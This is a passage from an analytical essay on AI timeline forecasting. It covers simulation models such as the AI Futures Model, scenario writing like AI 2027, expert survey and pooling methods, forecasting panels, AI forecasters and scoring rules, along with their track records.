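Filtering runs by evidence about one part of the model also changes the forecast for parts that nobody measured, because the forecasters made some inputs rise and fall together. A run in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold, for example, usually has other aggressive inputs. In the December 2025 version, 17% of all Lifland's runs had a taste feedback loop at least as strong as the old *AI 2027* model's, compared with 35% of those that automated coding in 2027.

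The danger is greatest when the evidence is a surprise. If the model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, one explanation is that the world resembles its most extreme runs, and another is that the model is wrong. Filtering considers only extreme runs. Suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and thinks a flawed model would leave a 30% chance of the observation. Bayes' rule gives:

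(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 65%

This person should therefore also take the observation that led to the February date as a sign that the model is probably flawed. A flaw would remove the reason for trusting February in particular, though the true date would not necessarily be later, since the model had just proved too slow. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

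The surviving runs can be checked against the present. In the median run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The evidence on this is mixed. In early results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on taste tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful. The forecast dates became later when runs also had to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to the November figure of 1.7 in six months is slower than in most runs that matched only the November figure.

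The 1.7 is also uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that doubling the growth of experiment compute would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold without extra help from AI. If this happened at Anthropic, the 1.7 used for filtering was too high.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers as productive as the figure requires. A sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. In OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3. This is far below seven, although the full speed-up must be larger than 1.3 because the estimate leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave.

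The evidence about what happens after SAR is even weaker. METR studied AI research at one company, while TED-AI has to master fields where data may be scarce and success hard to judge. To test how much this matters, ronbodkin (2026) altered the AI Futures Model in *AI Takeoff*. The altered model separates two skills: finding ideas that still work at larger scale and telling whether a measured gain has real value. If both improve by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. Both rates are guesses, and the METR assessment provides little basis for choosing between them.

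### Kwa's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model by Thomas Kwa. According to METR's *Notes*, he built it by reducing the AI Futures Model to eight parameters.

Kwa objected mainly to the time-horizon anchor. One parameter in the original model sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine that parameter, and that even rough estimates of a more direct measure, such as the speed-up from AI, would narrow the range much more. Lifland and colleagues moved toward this approach six months later.

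The two models still differ in how they treat research taste. Kwa's model doesn't distinguish it from software engineering, so AI research has a single level of automation. In the AI Futures Model, AI can finish automating coding while its taste is still mediocre, and its taste can later go far beyond the best human's and keep speeding up research. Separating the skills lets a modeller represent a bottleneck in one or runaway improvement in the other, but it requires several inputs with little data behind them. Someone who thinks taste is the decisive skill needs the AI Futures Model. Kwa's model is better suited to someone who doubts that anyone can measure taste yet, because it has fewer assumptions in which a mistake could go unnoticed.

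The milestones also differ. At 99% automation, people still do 1% of the work and can slow down the rest, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher does not need human help.

Much of the gap between the 2032 and 2027 forecasts comes from their publication dates. When Kwa published in February 2026, Lifland's median for full coding automation was also early 2032. METR's assessment of Anthropic came nine months later, so Kwa could not take it into account. Comparing the structures of the two models fairly would require giving both the same recent data.

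### Scenarios

A simulation model produces thousands of dates but little detail about what would happen along the way, whereas a scenario describes one path in detail. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, building each on the last, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, war games and comments from experts. After finishing an ending in which companies race ahead, they wrote a second one, from roughly the same starting point, in which development slows down.

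In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that people often talked about an AI takeover without working through what it would look like. Writing out each step exposes gaps that forecasters can miss when they give only a probability. For example, an author who writes that AI automates research in March must then decide who knows about it in April, what the government does and whether rivals can copy it. Scenarios with branches also help with decisions. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that compare what happens under different policies, because officials can learn little from a probability alone about whether their actions would change the outcome.

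Each event added to a scenario makes the whole path less likely. If a scenario has five developments, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is 59%. With 20 such developments the chance is 12%, or 1% if each is only 80% likely. Readers may still find a longer scenario more convincing because it explains how each event leads to the next.

Readers can also easily mistake a scenario's date for a median forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates, as Lifland's does. In his August forecast, the 50% date was 31 months after the 10% date, and the 90% date was 40 years after the 50% date.

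A scenario's whole path will almost certainly turn out wrong somewhere, so it is better to test its claims separately. Because *AI 2027* included published numbers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, could estimate that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. Critics can use the same numbers. Naam found that the task lengths in *AI 2027*, at 80% success, were more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work.

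### Whether the models can produce a jump

In each run of the AI Futures Model, AI's ability can rise very steeply but never jumps from one level to another, because the equations set the rate of software improvement at each moment. In 26% of Lifland's December 2025 runs, superintelligence arrived within a year of full coding automation, but even in these very fast runs, ability rose continuously.

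One input to the model sets whether AI becomes able to do the various coding tasks gradually, as its general ability grows, or nearly all at once. In the second case, research speeds up sharply over a short period. This resembles the missing-skill leaps described earlier, except that the model spreads the change over a narrow range of ability instead of a single point.

The spread of forecast dates does not measure the risk of a jump either. Kokotajlo's 10% chance of AC by January 2027 came mostly from uncertainty about how fast AI was already improving. A forecaster could remove much of that uncertainty with better measurements and still be surprised by a new training method.

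Kokotajlo wondered in December 2025 whether to give new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend. Adding jumps to a model would be simple. Past cases suggest a range that includes a 30% chance each year of a jump worth five months of progress. At that rate, a milestone two years away has a 51% chance of at least one jump before it and arrives about three months sooner on average. The past trend already includes some jumps, so the modeller would also have to lower the steady rate of progress between them. The median date might then hardly change, but more of the progress would come without warning.

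The August version took a small step towards modelling uneven progress by simulating the leading company's training runs, since a better algorithm has no effect until someone trains a model with it. In the simulations, this delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In practice, it could also mean that several months of algorithmic improvements reach users in one model. In the filtered runs, SAR arrives only about three months after METR's assessment. A company might release only one model in that time, so even a smooth rise could look like a jump to outsiders.

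## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and AI forecasters

Many inputs to simulation models are guesses by the few people who built the models. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Organisers can use it to get better inputs for a model, or to forecast the milestone directly without one.

### From choosing experts to a second round

Organisers first choose the panel. Staff at AI companies know most about the next models, and economists know more about how firms adopt technology. Superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, are practised at turning evidence into probabilities. A panel drawn from only one of these groups is likely to share that group's blind spots.

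Forecasting questions need answers that everyone will accept after the event. One suitable question is "Will METR report by 31 December 2027 that a public model has an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours?", because it specifies a measure, a date and the organisation whose report will settle the answer. "Will agents soon be fully autonomous?" is unsuitable because experts could still disagree about the answer years later.

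To forecast a date, each expert usually gives three quantiles, the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. Organisers often ask for the early and late years first, because people who start with a best guess tend to set their extremes too close to it. Organisers can then check the answers by asking how likely the milestone is by a given year. An expert whose median is 2032 but who sees a 60% chance of arrival by 2030 has contradicted herself and can decide which answer to change.

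In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity stops a famous professor from dominating, and the second round spreads facts that only one person knew. But people tend to move their answers towards the group's median whether or not it is right. An expert with a good reason to expect a jump may abandon that forecast after seeing that nobody else shares it, so organisers should circulate the reasons behind unusual answers as well as the numbers.

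### How pooling can hide a minority

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that some model released next year will be at least a year ahead of the trend. Eight say 2% and two say 60%.

| Pooling rule | Panel's forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 13.6% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.6% |
| Median | 2% |

All three rules are in common use, but none describes this panel. The median does not reflect the two dissenters. The mean includes them, but a reader who sees 14% will probably imagine ten mildly worried people, when two of the ten think the jump is more likely than not.

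A planner's response should depend on why the two disagree. The best estimate may be close to 60% if they work at a company where they have seen an unreleased model, but close to 2% if they have only read a persuasive scenario. Readers can ask about the reason only if the organisers publish the individual answers.

The choice of average can also shift a pooled date by years. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who track global risks, asked its members in spring 2026 when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Sentinel later listed the five medians as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. It published the middle one, 2031, but the mean is almost five years later.

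### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

Equal weights give a careless forecaster as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts first. In his method, each expert also gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

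Over many questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and 95th another 45%, and above the 95th 5%. Cooke scores the match between these expected shares, p, and the actual shares, s, over N seed questions:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s ln(s/p))

χ² is a random quantity with a chi-squared distribution (three degrees of freedom). The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges, and drops anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff. The table applies the method to 20 seed questions, assuming that all three experts have the same information score.

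| Expert | Below 5th | 5th–50th | 50th–95th | Above 95th | Calibration | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 72% |
| B | 1 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 0.38 | 28% |
| C | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.00002 | 0% |

Expert C's ranges were much too low, so C gets no weight. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 elicitations, mostly about health, the environment and engineering, and found that in most of them these weights did better than equal weights on held-back questions.

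The method is harder to apply to jumps in AI. Seed questions from a period of steady progress reward experts who extend the trend, including those who would never anticipate a break in it. The formula also requires independent results, but one strong model can push a dozen benchmark scores above everyone's 95th percentile in the same week. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few resolved forecasts for testing anyone's calibration. For a question about jumps, it seems safer to publish the equally weighted and performance-weighted results side by side and investigate any large difference.

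### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The largest survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest because it predates reasoning models. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, responded. Because the response rate was so low, respondents may differ from non-respondents, for example by being more interested in the long-term future of AI. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the survey as the most recent large one of its kind.

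The survey is best known for how much the wording of its questions changed the forecasts. Respondents who were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a combined 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the forecast date for automating all occupations should not be 69 years later than the date for all tasks. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as ability. That can't fully explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and may have pictured obstacles that the people asked about "every task"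 did not.

Forecasts about AI research, the job that matters most for the feedback loop, contain a similar contradiction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a 25% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by the early 2030s, but a median estimate of only 5% that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These estimates conflict because machines that outperformed people at every task could also do that job.

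Sarma and colleagues add that framing a question differently can move the forecast dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For instance, organisers can ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance by a given year. The forecast dates for both milestones had also moved earlier since the previous year's survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. Because the wording was the same in both years, the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than any single date.

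### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The main panel that now asks such questions regularly is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. It includes more than 300 experts, such as computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to represent the United States. Surveying the same people repeatedly shows whether they have changed their minds, which a new sample each year can't do.

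The panel also shows how much of the uncertainty is disagreement. For a pooled forecast that gives every expert the same weight:

total variance = average variance within experts' forecasts + variance between experts' means

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variance in forecasts. A typical expert's own range is therefore only about 70% (the square root of one half) as wide as the full spread.

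*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047.

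The 50% chance that the event happens by 2050 assumes that it happens at some point. The chance of that is 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. On these figures, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

The panel also forecast time horizons at 80% success. The best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table shows the doubling time implied by each group's median forecast for the end of 2026, and when the horizon would reach eight hours at that pace.

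| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Eight hours at that pace | Group's own median for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | 2037 |

Even the short-term forecasts implied slower growth than the recent trend. METR had estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate that would have taken it to nearly six hours by the end of the year. The long-term forecasts imply even slower growth, and the experts' two answers are consistent only if they expected growth to slow sharply in 2027.

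On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. Anthropic had announced that model almost two weeks before the survey opened, so when the survey opened, most of the progress the panel expected by December had already happened but had not yet been measured.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with how it settles questions. In 2025, it asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose something slower sees almost no chance that "rapid" will be the majority view. After criticism, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*. The newer AGI question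 does ask for a probability, but it is still the probability that people will hold a particular opinion.

### Metaculus and Sentinel

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can submit a probability distribution and revise it at any time. *AGI Timelines*, a newsletter, reported that in February 2026 the median on the site's main AGI question was 2031, after a year mostly at 2032–33, and that the 25th percentile had fallen to 2027. Sarma and colleagues describe a much larger shift over several years, with the predicted time until AGI falling from about 50 years to about five as of 2025, even on questions that require robotics.

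Sentinel's forecasters also revise their forecasts often, and so far they have done so faster than the LEAP panel. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that the group had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | Autumn 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI authors | Autumn 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 2116 |
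| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI | 2031 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Sentinel | Spring 2026 | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2031 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

Sentinel's milestone is harder to reach than LEAP's, yet in spring Sentinel's forecasters expected it 19 years earlier. They assumed that no slowdown or catastrophe would intervene, but that assumption is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in who answered. Anyone using any of these dates should therefore check how the group chose its members before examining the exact definition.

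### What experts can add to a trend line

Experts can use private knowledge that a curve fitted to public scores leaves out. For example, METR judged that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up. From that judgement, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Staff at AI companies can give a probability that reflects what they know without revealing trade secrets, but readers can't tell whether a forecast of 60% is based on inside knowledge or just follows prevailing opinion. Organisers could ask insiders and outsiders the same question and publish each group's answers separately. If the insiders' probability of a jump suddenly rose well above the outsiders', that would be a warning even if the insiders couldn't explain why.

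Experts can also estimate the probability of a break in the trend, which Epoch AI's interval leaves out, and they can answer conditional questions. In one of Sentinel's weekly reports, Sempere (2026) published two estimates of the chance of an American civil war by 2030, depending on whether a plan to elect presidents by national popular vote comes into force first. The pooled estimates differed little, at 2% if it does and 1.6% if it does not, but Sempere noted that one forecaster's estimate rose from 2.5% to 7%, which the pooled figures alone would not have shown.

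Governments would like such pairs of forecasts for AI policy, but a conditional probability doesn't measure a policy's effect. Fast progress might be more likely in worlds where governments license AI models simply because fast progress persuades governments to require licences. The difference between the two forecasts can't show the effect of licensing unless forecasters hold such common causes fixed.

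### Where expert forecasts go wrong

When forecasting, people start from the present and adjust too little. The LEAP panel's forecasts of time horizons seem to follow this pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most. Forecasters used to geopolitics, where most things stay as they are, are usually right to assume little change, but that assumption works poorly for a quantity that doubles several times a year.

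A large panel also contains less information than its size suggests, because its members read the same reports. If every pair of experts' errors has a correlation of r, then n experts are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 300 is about as informative as 3.3 independent experts. Doubling the panel to 600 barely changes that number. Adding one expert with different evidence would help more than adding hundreds who have all studied METR's graph.

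Disagreement between forecasters is hard to interpret when the milestone is vaguely defined. One reader asked Sentinel to define superintelligence more precisely, and wrote that his own median could be anything from a few years to a few centuries away depending on the definition. Sentinel answered that a more precise definition wasn't worth much effort for a weekly publication. But its forecasters' medians were 20 years apart, and nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from different expectations about AI rather than different definitions of superintelligence.

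Experts may also be slow to change their views. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth wave, the institute asked 264 of LEAP's experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI is likely to be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which electricity would be an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their ratings by no more than a point.

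This alone does not prove that forecasters update too slowly, since nine months of news need not change a view of 2040 very much. The stronger evidence is that their predicted dates keep moving in the same direction. A forecaster who expects her next revision to be towards an earlier date should make it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that each was too small.

### Asking directly about a jump

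Most surveys ask when a milestone will arrive, but a date can't show whether the expert expects steady progress or a leap. LEAP's fourth wave, on AI research and development, came closer to measuring this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute designed the wave to obtain forecasts about the feedback loop. But experts could expect a strong feedback loop and still expect each model to be only a small step from the last.

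A direct question needs a trend line that nobody can redraw afterwards. The organisers could fit a line to the ECI scores of record-setting models released before 1 January 2027, publish it, and ask:

- What is the chance that a model released in 2027 will score at least 5.8 points above the line when it comes out, equal to five months of progress? What about 14 points, or a year?
- If one does, what is the chance that the best model a year later will be further above the same line?
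- What is the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 if there is such a jump, and if there is not?
- What is the chance that a company will use such a model internally for more than three months before the public hears of it?

The second question distinguishes a one-off jump from a faster trend, and the last covers jumps that would not show up in public scores.

The threshold for a jump has to be well above the noise in the scores. With random error of 1.8 points per score and seven record-setting models a year, a threshold of two months' progress would give a 51% chance of at least one false jump, even if every model were exactly on trend. With a threshold of five months' progress, the chance would be below 1%.

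The third question also exposes inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an expert has already put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 at 10%. She now sees a 30% chance of a jump, and thinks the milestone has a 50% chance with a jump and 10% without one:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%

The organisers learned from the four numbers that her first answer left out the jump, which they could not have learned from a single date. She can still revise any of the four.

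### AI models as forecasters

AI models now compete against people in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, whose questions come from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

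The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them to newer questions. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed record of human performance. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

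Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that by August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. A program that copied the price would have ranked near the top. Questions about a jump in AI usually have no actively traded market to copy.

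A live contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier they had won by 20. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so averaging all the bots was much worse than choosing them by their results. This gives some support to Cooke's approach.

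AI progress seems to be harder to forecast than most subjects, for both people and AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since 5% events should happen one time in twenty, but nearly all the misses have been underestimates.

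*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how well AI models forecast scientific advances. The researchers built CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 advances in eight disciplines between January 2024 and March 2026, and tested six models on events after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But no model got more than 53% right on whether an advance would happen by a given date, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

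When the models had to name a date, their answers were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving them a web search limited to earlier information reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

These results are weaker evidence against forecasts of AI than they appear. The yes-or-no questions are about very specific findings, and many of the false ones are true findings with a detail changed. For example, GPT-5.4 answered "no" to a question about a new kind of opioid compound when the correct answer was "yes", partly on the grounds that such a specific result rarely appears by a set date. That reasoning is sensible and would work better on broad milestones. The date forecasts have a selection problem, because CUSP contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. A well-calibrated forecaster who thought an advance might come in 2025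 or in 2029 would look late on every question that made it into the set. The models tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Still, they err in the same direction as people do when forecasting AI.

AI models are also weak on conditional questions. Alexander writes that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still thought the models worse than top superforecasters. To measure whether models can predict the effect of a change, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. Researchers can't replay AI development this way, so good results in Freeciv would only partly show whether AI forecasters can predict a policy's effects.

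The clearest advantage of AI forecasters is that researchers can easily question them many times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several models update their estimates of the chances of AI-related and other catastrophes in close to real time, whereas LEAP's members can answer only a limited number of surveys. Researchers could ask a model the same question about a jump in fifty wordings, each time with no memory of its earlier answers, and measure the wording effect that separated the 2047 and 2116 forecasts. The repeated answers would not be independent evidence, however, because models trained on much the same text will tend to make the same errors. The models also lack any information a company has kept private unless someone gives it to them.

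## How the methods have scored, and what each does with a jump

A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. A forecaster who gave a jump a 5% chance may have judged the evidence perfectly and still seen one happen. Comparing people, trend lines and simulations therefore requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

### Scoring a forecast

Two rules are common for yes-or-no questions:

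Brier score = (p − o)²

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Here p is the forecast probability of "yes", and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both rules. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on the first and 0.69 on the second. Both rules are proper, which means forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe.

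The Brier and log scores differ most on unlikely events. If a jump happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, and one who gave it 1% has 0.98, which is not much worse. Their log scores are 2.3 and 4.6, and anyone who gave the jump 0% gets an infinitely bad score. The log score is therefore better for comparing forecasts of jumps, though a single mistaken 0% makes a forecaster's average infinitely bad, however good their other forecasts were.

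For a numerical forecast, the log score uses the height of the probability curve at the actual result. Suppose two forecasters predict next year's best ECI score using a normal distribution centered on the trend line, one with a standard deviation of 2 points and the other with 6.

| Result | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| On the trend line | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Five months ahead (5.8 points) | 5.8 | 3.2 |
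| A year ahead (14 points) | 26.1 | 5.4 |

The narrow forecast scores better in an ordinary year but much worse after a jump. If every other year is exactly on trend, it has the better average only when jumps worth five months of progress happen in fewer than about 29% of years. Past cases suggested a 15% to 50% chance of a jump each year, so either forecast could have the better average. A single jump worth a year of progress would cancel the narrow forecast's advantage from 19 ordinary years.

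### The early contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, the best model in 2021 scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The result was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their forecast. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5% (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*). The forecasters were too optimistic about only one benchmark, which tests whether models can resist images altered to fool them.

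The MATH miss was so large partly because of luck. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. Had it closed a day earlier, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be on some questions, but Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, had no such limit, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, four years after the question closed.

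The following year, Steinhardt published his own forecasts, listing the likely sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. One forecaster had declined to answer an MMLU question elsewhere because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

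The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred. In the table, QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

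| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average log score | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The four outcomes would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they aren't, because the same advances in language models helped with all of them. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off on these.

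The tournament also compares people with trend lines most directly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which helps both rules.

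### The record since 2025

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated that progress, superforecasters and the public had underestimated it more, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd also checked his own forecasts. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, predicting 6 hours when most of the panel expected 3.

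Other records support several of these figures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives 40.7% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025. METR's May result for Mythos confirms that the panel's forecast for December came true at least seven months early. Todd's estimate that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September fits the company's filing, which reported $17 billion for the third quarter.

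The claim that almost everyone was too slow needs a qualification. Epoch AI's article covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, and half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
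| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |

Some of these forecasters had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, more than half of the year's rise. The forecasters as a group did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected three leading companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. On whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, and autonomy, their median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

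Todd's view of company leaders is harder to confirm. He suggests that things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions, and three of the four failures came from Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The site counts a missed deadline as a failure even if the event happens soon after, so its count doesn't refute Todd's rule. But Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Almost a year after that deadline, which is most of the extra time Todd would allow, METR still found models worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

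The largest error was in mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's AI apparently solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, about 28 years earlier, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

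### Cotra's forecast for 2026

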